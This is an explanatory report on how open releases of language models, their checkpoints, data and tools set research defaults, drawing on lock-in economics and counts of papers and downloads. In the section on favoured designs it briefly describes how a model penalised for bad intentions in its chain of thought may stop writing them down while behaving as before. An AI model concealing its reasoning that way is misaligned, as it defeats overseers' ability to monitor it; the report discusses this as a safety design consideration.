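# How Open Releases of Models and Tools Set What AI Researchers Study

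## What a release contains and what it could change

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, to improve the predictions. Training at that scale costs more than most academic groups can pay, so they study models that others have trained and released. A field tends to settle on one or two of these as its research default, meaning the model, design or tool that researchers use unless they have a reason to choose another.

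The choice of models to release matters to people concerned with AI safety. Researchers test methods for understanding and controlling AI systems on the models available to them, and a method that works on one design may fail on another. Some people also think certain designs would be easier to understand or control than the usual one, and hope a well-made release could lead researchers to switch to them.

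### How a language model is built

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the parts of a language model for readers outside computer science. The model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of blocks, where the weights transform them. The developer fixes the model's architecture, meaning the rules for how information moves through the stack, before training sets the weights.

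Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from blocks that each work in two steps. In the attention step, each position in the text takes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, so a name on the first page can affect a prediction on the tenth. A small network then processes each position separately. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, do not use attention. They read the text in order and update a fixed-size state at every token. This saves memory on long texts, but the model cannot recover information that the state did not keep.

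A base model has learned only to predict text, before any further training for chat or reasoning. Training or adapting a released model further produces a derivative, and the starting model is called the derivative's base. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, for instance by switching off one component and seeing which predictions change.

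### Why academics study other people's models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the training time for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This cost covers little beyond applying a training recipe the developers had already worked out.

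Academic budgets are much smaller. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget to rent cloud computers. Four H100s would take about 39 years to supply the GPU-hours that went into the Olmo model. The survey was small and recruited people by word of mouth and social media, but published papers show a similar pattern. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and only 13.3% of the papers concerned pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. That median may be somewhat low, because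 few papers state how many GPUs they used, and when Hao and colleagues asked authors, nearly half reported more than their papers stated.

Work on a released model easily fits such a budget. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compares the effects of different training stages across Olmo, Qwen, Pythia, Mistral and other families. Its main measurements and training runs took about 135 GPU-hours, and earlier rounds of measurement took about as many, compared with nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours for the Olmo run.

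Academics can still train small models if they are patient and fairly well equipped. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that, with tuned software, four A100s (an older Nvidia chip) could reproduce Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, in 18 days. On the same four chips, the 2.8-billion version would need 71 days and the 6.9-billion version 170. Yet only 17% of respondents reported pretraining even models below a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues think this reluctance harms the field, and they give the example of CLIP, a model that links images to text. Researchers attributed CLIP's success to its training objective, and it was about three years before controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

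Few organisations still supply the larger models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

### What a developer can release

"Open" can mean several things. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a release and sorts them into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation. The middle class adds the training and testing code, and the highest adds the datasets and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved part-way through training. The framework distinguishes completeness (how many components the developer supplies) from openness (whether the licence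 on each component lets people use, change and share it). In this report, an open-weight model is any model whose weights people can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually its checkpoints.

For research purposes the 17 components reduce to six.

| Part | What it is | A kind of study that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The parameters at the end of training | Switching off single components to see which behaviour changes |
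| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights from earlier in training | Finding out when an ability or a bias appears |
| Training data | The text the model learned from, ideally in its original order | Checking whether a test question was in the training text |
| Training code | The programs and settings of the training run | Repeating part of the run with one thing altered |
| Analysis software | Tools for testing a model or looking inside it | Repeating someone else's measurement on another model |
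| Licence | The terms of use | Publishing a derivative for others to build on |

Releasing a model's weights, even with nothing else, lets researchers do more kinds of work. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) read 258 papers that needed access to weights and 137 that used closed models, which are available only through the developer's website or programming interface. Researchers using closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers. Those with weights did seven other kinds of work as well. The most common was fine-tuning, or training a model a little further on a specific task or subject, which appeared in 67% of the papers that needed weights; 27% examined the model's internals. Miller and colleagues selected these papers for that need, so the percentages don't describe the field as a whole.

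Checkpoints and data are most useful when released together. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with 154 checkpoints for each and the exact order of the training data. This let them study when a model's accuracy on a question begins to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in its training text. In models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, the dependence appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, which the finished models alone could not have shown. They also used the training code to rerun the last stretch of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which lowered the models' scores on a measure of gender bias.

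Undisclosed training data can undermine a study that seems to need only a model's weights. Many researchers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments of this sort started from models with undisclosed training data. If that data included the test problems, scores can rise even when the rewards are meaningless, and the experimenter cannot tell what caused the gain. They therefore released problems that they had checked against Olmo's training text.

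Licences rarely prevent a study, but they can restrict what researchers do with its products. The models used in *What a Weight Update Buys* have licences ranging from the permissive Apache 2.0 to Meta's Llama licence and a non-commercial one, and all of them allow research evaluation. White and colleagues note that some developers forbid using a model's outputs to train other models, which would rule out some derivatives. A release can also restrict access separately from its licence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss model, describes Apache-licensed weights and fully public training data, with a gate that users must pass before downloading.

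Fully open releases are now a recognisable type. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained entirely on AMD's chips, cites nine earlier papers as precedents for releasing checkpoints from every major stage of training, along with the data mixtures and code.

### Successive defaults

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, and for some years it was the obvious model to experiment on. In 2021, Stanford researchers used it to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model without updating most of its parameters. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-3, which it offered only through its own service. EleutherAI, an open research collective, released the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J as open alternatives in 2021. Because it had trained them on a public dataset, GPT-J became one of the few models researchers could use to study how training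 text affects which facts a model gets right.

Meta's Llama followed, with Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024. Hao and colleagues found it was the most used model in the conference papers they studied. The French company Mistral AI released its first model in autumn 2023, and researchers adopted it widely, though more often alongside Llama than instead of it. Alibaba released Qwen the same autumn, but it drew far less attention at first and became a default only after more than two years and several further versions. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) counted use across the sciences and found that Qwen had overtaken Llama in research papers by 2026.

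Pythia, released in April 2023, became the default model for studying how models work internally and how they change during training. Researchers in that field still use it in 2026, although it never led in general use and newer models far outperform it.

### The argument for releasing a favoured design

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, and some people expect certain design choices to make it easier by leaving less hidden or less to go wrong. One is to make the model's weights sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI with most weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. The part of the model that performed each of a set of simple programming tasks was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary "dense" model of equal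 predictive skill. A second proposal is to avoid penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. A model penalised for them during training may learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before, which would make the text less useful as a warning. A third is to filter the training data, for example by removing detailed material on biological weapons, so that the model never acquires the knowledge.

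The case for spreading such a design by releasing it has three links:

1. A release changes what researchers study.
2. What researchers study changes what leading developers build.
3. What those developers build is safer as a result.

The argument requires all three links to hold, and evidence for one is little evidence for the others. The sparse models are an example of a single design for which the three links have very different levels of support.

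Gao and colleagues published their models' weights and the code for viewing the circuits. Eight months later, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used one of these models to study whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters. On their strictest test, this worked for 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled, compared with 0.4% in the smallest Pythia model, a dense model included for comparison. The release therefore led other people to study the design. However, one follow-up is far from making the design a default, and a fair test of the release's effect would also require knowing what these researchers would have studied otherwise.

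Leading developers seem unlikely to adopt sparse models. Gao and colleagues, who built them, call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They hope instead to use sparse models to explain dense ones, by training one of each together with a translation between the two. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to leading models once someone finds a way to break those models into parts people can understand. If either plan works, research on a favoured design could influence leading developers who never adopt it.

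A readable model helps with safety only if somebody learns something useful by reading it. One small example comes from Gao and colleagues, who traced how a sparse model handled a toy task, tracking nested brackets in code. They saw that the model averaged a signal over the whole list, and predicted from this that long lists would cause errors. They did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

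### Default architecture and default family

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name. When researchers moved from Llama to Qwen, they changed family but kept the transformer architecture. Models from different families can be even more alike. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from Biderman and colleagues has the same architecture as a GPT-Neo model and one from Meta's OPT family, and the same number of parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens into numbers. Stoltz and colleagues list families from 23 organisations, and only a few, such as Jamba and Zamba, include state-space components. A release can therefore gain many users without changing which architecture the field uses.

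A popular model family can also spread a design choice. Biderman and colleagues kept Pythia close to common practice because they meant it as a baseline, but they used separate tables for reading tokens in and writing predictions out, since earlier work suggested that this made interpretability easier. Everyone who chose Pythia for its checkpoints got the separate tables too.

The three favoured designs face different obstacles for this reason. Filtered data and unpenalised reasoning text change only the training, so a model family with them can be an ordinary transformer that runs on researchers' existing software. Sparse weights also fit inside a transformer, but they greatly reduce its capability. Getting researchers to adopt a state-space model would require displacing the default architecture, and many of the tools for looking inside models are designed for models with attention.

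## Theory: why researchers settle on one model and what could displace it

A researcher who picks a state-space model cannot use many of the tools that colleagues have built for transformers, and each colleague who picks a transformer is likely to add more. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next person as more people use it. W. Brian Arthur analyzed competition between two such technologies in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. The Economic Journal published it in 1989, and it became the standard account of how a market can get stuck with one option.

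### A model of competing technologies

In the model, people arrive one at a time, and each must choose technology A or technology B and keep it. Half of them, type R, initially prefer A, and the other half, type S, initially prefer B. Nobody knows the order of arrival, so the next person is equally likely to be either type. Each person's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects their initial preference, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already chosen the same technology.

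| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds for types R and S, respectively. Type R prefers A, so aR is larger than bR; type S prefers B, so bS is larger than aS.

At first everyone follows their own preference, and A's lead over B drifts up and down at random. If B gets far enough ahead, though, even type R does better by choosing it. With r and s positive, type R switches to B when

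nA − nB < (bR − aR) / r

and type S switches to A when

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

Past either threshold, every new adopter picks the leading technology, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur shows that with an unlimited supply of adopters, the lead is certain to cross one of the thresholds eventually, but which technology wins depends on which adopters happened to arrive early.

Suppose, for illustration, that each type values its preferred option at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. Everyone then picks the same option once its lead passes 20, which takes about 440 arrivals on average. If each earlier adopter added 0.2, the threshold would fall to 10 and the average wait to about 120 arrivals. Lock-in also deepens with time. In the 0.1 case, once A leads by 100, B has to improve by more than 8 points to win back even those who originally preferred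 it, and at a lead of 200 by more than 18.

Arthur concludes that a small subsidy to the losing technology does nothing after lock-in, but the same subsidy can decide the outcome if it comes early, while the lead is still shifting. Under diminishing returns, by contrast, the technology that has fallen behind becomes the more attractive one, so the two share the market and early chance events cancel out.

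### Researchers as adopters

In research, the fixed part of the payoff is how well a model suits the question. Someone studying how abilities develop during training needs checkpoints and might at first prefer Pythia, while someone studying conversation needs a capable chat model and might prefer Llama. The growing part comes from earlier users' published results, which give the next researcher numbers to compare with, and from their software, which saves weeks of work. Reviewers who have read many papers on one model may also come to expect it as a baseline, so an author who leaves it out has to explain why. The values of r and s would be large for an interpretability researcher who relies on other people's tools, and small for someone who only sends prompts and reads the answers.

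The part treated as fixed can also change. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), which examines how the choice of tests affects which machine-learning methods look best, points out that a recognised class of models attracts follow-up work and tuning, which improve its results. A popular model can therefore end up measurably better than a rival that started out equally good.

Other features of research weaken lock-in. Arthur's adopters choose once, but researchers choose again with every project, and old results lose value as models age. The returns also level off. Researchers need to adapt an analysis tool to a new model only once, and the hundredth paper on a model probably helps the next author less than the tenth did. Questions already answered on the default model may also leave less to publish. Arthur notes that two technologies can coexist when returns level off. He gives the example of two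 kinds of cotton-spinning machine that shared the market into the 1920s because users' needs differed and one machine could handle a wider range of cotton. Pythia seems to hold a similar place in interpretability, alongside more capable models in general use.

Expectations could help keep the current model in place or help displace it. When people choose a common standard, the benefit to each depends on future adopters as well as past ones, and Arthur thinks a belief about which standard will win can become self-fulfilling. A researcher who wants later papers to build on their results has reason to prefer a model family whose developer seems likely to keep releasing new versions.

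### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Let a researcher's payoff from a model be

quality + 30 × fit − 5 if the researcher has to switch

where quality is a score for how well the model itself serves the study, and fit is the share of the needed tools and prior work that is compatible with the model. An incumbent with quality 70 and fit 0.6 scores 70 + 18 = 88, with nothing to subtract because the researcher already uses it. A newcomer has to beat 88 after paying the 5 points.

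| Newcomer's fit | How it might come about | Quality needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The makers release weights and little else | Above 91.5 |
| 0.4 | The makers port the main tools | Above 81 |
| 0.6 | The newcomer matches the incumbent's fit | Above 75 |
| 1.0 | Everything the researcher needs is compatible | Above 63 |

Porting the tools lowers the quality a newcomer needs by 10.5 points without any change to the model. This matters most for designs whose makers cannot easily raise their quality, such as weight-sparse transformers. Such a design could still displace a higher-quality incumbent, but only if it fit the researcher's work much better. At equal quality, the newcomer would need a fit of about 0.77.

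The incumbent's developer can also release a new version. If that version has quality 78, keeps the old fit of 0.6 and has no switching cost, it scores 96. The newcomer, with a fit of 0.4, now needs quality above 89 to beat it. A group planning a release has to compete with the model researchers will be using when the release comes out, which may be better than the one they use today.

The weight of 30 would vary between researchers. For someone who gives fit a weight of only 10, the incumbent scores 76, and the newcomer with almost no tools needs 80.5 instead of 91.5. Researchers who depend little on earlier work should therefore switch first, and whatever they build raises the newcomer's fit for everyone else.

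### Whether the winner is simply better

None of this shows that a widely used model is worse than the ones it beat. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued for decades that the famous cases of lock-in are weaker than they look. The best known is the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur called manifestly inefficient, citing a report that the Dvorak layout was 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined records of typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

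In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that they think other economists confuse. An early choice can have lasting effects and do no harm, as when two options were equally good. It can also turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. In the third case, which they call remediable, people knew or could have found out that another option was better and had a feasible way to get it, but did not take it. They count only this case as a market failure, and they say nobody has convincingly documented one.

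Their main example is home video. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. It also won separately in Europe and Japan, which would be unlikely if luck had decided the outcome.

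Liebowitz and Margolis also object that the adopters in the model know too little. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, so everyone adopts A, even though B becomes the better choice once enough people use it. But if people can see that B will be better, and expect others to see it too, they can go straight to B. If only one party sees it, that party can buy the rights to B, pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones.

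This last argument applies only partly to open models. A developer that gives away its weights under a permissive licence cannot charge later users, so it has less reason to pay early ones. A charity or a government could pay early users without needing the money back, but it would still have to know which design was better, and most favoured designs have not been proven better.

Several kinds of evidence could separate lock-in from quality:

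- **The effect of porting tools.** When someone adapts existing software to a model and changes nothing else, quality stays the same and fit rises. If use of the model then grows faster than use of similar models without a port, fit matters.
- **The result in separate communities.** If subfields or countries with little contact all settle on the same model, quality is the likelier cause. Different winners suggest history, provided the communities need the same things from a model. AI researchers share software and reviewers across borders, so this test is weaker for them than it was for video recorders.
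- **The speed of escape.** A clearly better newcomer should take over quickly if quality rules, and slowly or never if researchers have become locked in.
- **A fair comparison.** Researchers could test the popular model against a neglected one after giving both the same amount of tuning. This removes some of the popular model's advantage, but nobody can add back the years of improvement that the neglected design never had.

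Liebowitz and Margolis think claims about that missing improvement can't be proved or refuted, and they have a point. But this also makes their own position hard to test in the same cases. Qwen's displacement of Llama shows at least that researchers can leave a default model family, but tools carry over far more easily between two transformers than from a transformer to a different architecture.

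### Chips and software

Fit also depends on machines that researchers did not design. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives.

Her main case is the neural network, the broad class of programs that includes language models. Most of the methods for training deep networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers did not widely accept these networks until decades later. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors were bad at this because they had to move all their data through a single narrow channel. GPUs, which were sold for video games, could do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised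 cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, languages designed to handle logical rules. These languages suited the rule-based systems that dominated the field but made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. When she wrote, developing a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years. That investment paid off only if the chip's intended use lasted more than three years, so manufacturers design for models that already have customers. She cites 2019 work on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about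 current systems. Chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right.

One of Hooker's examples is networks in which scattered individual weights are zero. The chips of 2020 could not take advantage of those zeros, though she thought the next few generations probably would. Weight-sparse transformers, a favoured design, have zeros scattered in much the same way, so hardware may be part of the reason they are so inefficient.

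Hooker concedes that it is hard to say how much hardware explains, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Her central case also involves a neglected idea that turned out to be right. People don't tell such stories about ideas that suited the hardware badly and would have failed anyway, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often good ideas lose out because of hardware.

She also argues that a breakthrough needs several things to go right at once, and that a failure in any of them can prevent it. This complicates the worked example, which lets high quality make up for missing tools. If a design runs so badly on existing chips that nobody can train it at a useful size, its makers cannot show that it has high quality, and porting the analysis software would not help them.

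### When firms release models

Researchers can settle only on a model that somebody has released. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) models how a profit-seeking firm decides whether to release one.

The firm has a language model of quality q, which is at least as good as the best open alternative. It also owns a share of the applications that could use such a model, and other companies own the rest. If it keeps the model closed, it can sell them access. If it releases the model, it gives up that income, but everyone who builds on the model helps to improve it:

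- Released: next quality = q + ψ × (the firm's computing) + φ × (everyone else's computing)
- Closed: next quality = q + ψ × (the firm's computing)

ψ and φ stand for how efficiently each side's work turns into improvement. When the firm stays closed, outsiders who use the open alternative improve that instead, which reduces the firm's future sales. The idea that a release stimulates outside work rests partly on Habibi's own estimate that researchers became more active after Meta released Llama.

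A firm with a small lead over the open alternative cannot charge much for access, so it releases its model; above a certain lead, it does better by selling access. Consistent with this, Habibi found that among 86 models, each additional 10 points of lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge scored out of 100, was associated with a 10–11 percentage point lower chance of release. This is a correlation, and it covers only models for which he could obtain or estimate a score.

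In Habibi's economic model, a firm's willingness to release a language model first rises with the firm's size and then falls. A small firm owns few applications that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to earn income by selling access. A mid-sized firm gains more from outside improvements than it loses in sales. A firm that owns most of the applications does so much of the work itself that outsiders add little, so it has less reason to release. Habibi says the numbers he used are not meant literally, so the results don't show where any real company sits on this curve. But he argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of everything language models could be used for. In his data, Google, Meta and Microsoft were indeed about 21 percentage points more likely to release a model than other for-profit developers, after allowing for the model's lead.

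By the same calculation, firms have a stake in how well outsiders can improve open models. A firm with a small lead gains if outsiders become better at this, while a firm that is far ahead gains if they become worse. Researchers who depend on a company's releases could therefore lose them when that company pulls ahead.

Habibi does not model non-profits, so the following is an inference from his model. A small non-profit, like the small firm, owns few applications, but it doesn't need to sell access if its aim is to influence research. It does need people to use what it releases. In Habibi's model outsiders always take the best free option, so releasing anything worse changes nothing. He also assumes that a new model costs more to build as the best open one improves, and finds that once good open models exist, only larger firms profit from building another. Under these assumptions, a small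 non-profit would waste its money by building one.

Pythia is a counterexample. Researchers still choose it for its checkpoints and training data, which Habibi's single measure of quality leaves out. A small non-profit is more likely to succeed by supplying something the large firms don't than by trying to match them on general ability.

### Predictions for models

If increasing returns are strong, we should expect most research to use a handful of models at any one time, with separate defaults in subfields whose needs differ. We should also expect researchers to switch model families much more often than architectures, because most tools still work with a new family.

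A release that comes with working versions of the field's usual tools should gain more users than an equally good one without them, and the difference should be largest among researchers who study models' internals. The same release should have more effect in a new subfield, or after a developer stops updating the current default, than against a default that is still improving. If a design is already far behind, one-off help such as a single grant or a narrow win on a benchmark should have little lasting effect.

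Large companies should supply most of the strongest open models and withdraw them as their lead grows. Small non-profits should gain users mainly where they offer data, checkpoints or tools that those companies withhold.

If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, a clearly better model should instead replace the default within months in every subfield that needs the same things from a model, and porting the usual tools to a model should have little effect on how many people use it.

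## Counts of papers, downloads and derivative models

Several groups have counted the papers that use each model, the downloads of its files and the derivatives people build from it. These counts help test whether research concentrates on a few models. Qwen leads the open-weight models on all three, but the rankings below it differ, sometimes widely, because each count covers a different activity and a different group of people.

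### Papers that used a model

Dunivin made the largest count of papers, starting from the full text of 21.3 million scientific articles. Searching them for model names is not enough. In most papers "solar" refers to the sun and not to the language model SOLAR, and authors often discuss models they have never run. Dunivin therefore filtered the results in four steps:

1. A dictionary of model names, grouped into 98 families, found possible matches in 339,787 papers.
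2. A classifier (a small model trained to sort passages of text) checked whether ambiguous names really referred to a language model. This left 220,844 papers.
3. A second classifier judged from the surrounding words whether the paper's authors had used the model or only mentioned it. This left 178,531.
4. A third classifier removed statements in which authors disclose that a chatbot helped them with tasks such as writing or coding. This left 167,451.

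About half of the papers with a matching name failed one of these checks. Of those that passed, 157,446 appeared between January 2023 and June 2026.

The classifiers make mistakes. Dunivin trained the first two on labels from a larger language model, after comparing that model's labels with 150 hand-coded passages for each task. On held-out passages, the classifier that identifies use matched the larger model's labels 89% of the time. The errors probably inflate the counts somewhat, because a paper counts as using a family if even one of its passages passes the classifiers.

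Dunivin then separates papers that use one model family from papers that use several. Single-family papers usually apply a model to a task, such as sorting medical notes. Multi-family papers usually compare models, so they are more likely to be research on AI itself. The division is crude, as Dunivin says, because computer science is the main topic of 71% of the multi-family papers but also of 56% of the single-family papers. The shares for January to June 2026 were as follows.

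| Model family | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI's closed models) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google's open-weight models) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight models) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

The last column adds up to far more than 100% because each multi-family paper used about 3.5 families on average.

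GPT, Qwen and Llama together account for three quarters of the single-family papers. Increasing returns would produce this concentration, but so would researchers simply choosing the best models. Researchers have not stayed with a default model family for long, however. GPT's share of single-family papers was 80.9% in 2023. Llama peaked at 58.7% of multi-family papers in 2024 and at 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025.

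The share of papers that test more than one model family also grew, from 45% in 2023 to 64% in 2026, which should help new families. A researcher who already tests three families can add a fourth without dropping the default, so the effort of switching matters less. But being the fourth model in a comparison is a much weaker kind of uptake than being the only model a researcher chose.

### Different defaults in different places

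Among single-family papers, the odds of using an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high for those with a first or last author at a Chinese institution as for those with no visible link to China. Dunivin adjusted this figure for publication date and research field. For example, if 30 of every 100 papers with no visible link to China used an open-weight model, about 49 of every 100 papers from Chinese institutions would.

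The difference between papers from Chinese institutions and papers with no link to China comes almost entirely from Chinese models. By Dunivin's adjusted estimates for 2026, 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2% of papers with no link to China. Other open-weight families were used in 15.0% of papers from Chinese institutions and 18.5% of papers with no link to China. If researchers at Chinese institutions had chosen models mainly for their openness, they would likely have used more of these other families too.

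A community can therefore have its own default, as the theory allows when needs or tools differ. Dunivin cannot say whether language, price, ease of access or colleagues' habits explain this default. The estimates are also incomplete, because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 single-family papers that used Qwen. In 2026, open-weight models had a 35.8% share among papers with a known country and 44.0% among all single-family papers, so the missing papers are clearly not a random selection.

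Chinese and American researchers use each other's models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) cites an analysis by the magazine WIRED of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Llama was a key element in over 100 of these papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen was part of more than 60 with American authors.

### How the counting rule changes the ranking

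Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* counts mentions only in the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI preprints submitted between December 2022 and August 2026. By this count, Llama was still ahead of Qwen in the third quarter of 2026, with 1.92% of preprints against 1.30%. In Dunivin's figures, Qwen was well ahead in the first half of the year.

Both could be right. Researchers name a model in the abstract when it is central to their contribution, but a paper that tests its method on four models may list them only in the body. A count of abstracts misses most of that routine use. It also includes papers that mention a model without using it, as Keenable acknowledges. Hand-checking suggests this second problem is serious. Miller and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for eight open model families, reviewed 557 results and found that 258 involved work requiring the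 weights. The rate was 66% for Mistral and only 12% for Falcon, a family from the United Arab Emirates.

Even Dunivin's published table has no separate lines for Pythia, Olmo or Mamba, the releases that matter most to the argument about favoured designs. They presumably fall under the remaining open-weight families, which together appear in 7.0% of single-family papers and 31.2% of multi-family ones. Research use of a state-space model such as Mamba could double without changing those shares much. Dunivin's wider "Other" group, which includes many academic and older open-weight models, has shrunk since 2024, but that decline doesn't show whether use of any particular model fell.

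### What researchers did with the weights

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read far fewer papers than Dunivin processed, but they recorded what the researchers did and sorted the work into eight kinds of use.

| Kind of use | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, to widen a model's general knowledge | Yes |
| Compression, to make a model more efficient | Yes |
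| Combining models, or linking text with images | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking, to measure how models and chips perform together | Yes |
| Modification of the model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | Mostly |
| Examination of the model's internals | Mostly |
| Prompting | No |

The two "mostly" entries reflect the fact that some developers of closed models sell limited forms of fine-tuning or inspection through their own services.

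These categories matter to anyone who wants a release to draw attention to a design. Researchers who only prompt a model can ignore its architecture, but those who compress the model or examine its internals have to deal with it, and may build tools that later users of the same architecture can adopt. Ten papers on compression or internals could therefore do more for the design than a hundred based only on prompting, even though they would add less to a count of papers.

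The sample cannot show which model family is most popular, because Miller and colleagues chose families that were already popular and performed well, then reviewed at most the 100 most-cited papers for each. Pythia was not among the eight families, so much of the interpretability research that relies on it is probably missing. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, before Qwen took the lead. The total of 258 counts some papers under more than one family, and 242 are distinct.

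### Downloads

Most developers of open models host them on Hugging Face, which publishes download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads. By March 2026, Qwen had reached 942 million and Llama 476 million.

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A researcher who fetches a model again for every experiment can add dozens of downloads, while a company can serve a million customers from one. Some automatic software tests also fetch a model each time someone changes the code. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but still the best available.

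The noise is worst for small models, which take few resources to download and run. Models below 10 billion parameters receive about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other organisations combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia.

Lambert and Brand also warn that developers may use one small model with an unusual architecture in automated tests to represent every model of that type. A small state-space or weight-sparse model could therefore be downloaded many times even if hardly anyone studied it.

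Download counts are hard to interpret, as Pythia shows. By May 2026, three years after release, its 160-million-parameter version had 13.4 million downloads, the eighth most among models with fewer than a billion parameters. All the models from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo, had 14.8 million between August 2025 and late March 2026. Researchers certainly use the small Pythia model, but there are far too few of them to account for millions of manual downloads. Automated downloads probably make up most of the total, and nobody outside Hugging Face can easily filter them out.

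Download counts also combine research and business use. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts on the site. This may partly explain why Gemma does so much better in downloads than in papers. Google's *Inside the Gemmaverse* reports a billion downloads, slightly more than Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen by March 2026, but Qwen appears in more than four times as many papers. The two download totals may cover different dates, websites and versions, so they can't be used to rank the families, but they do show that a family can have a very large number of downloads without a matching share of research.

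Downloads, like papers, are concentrated on a few models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. Some of these downloads must come from automatic tests that repeatedly fetch the same few models.

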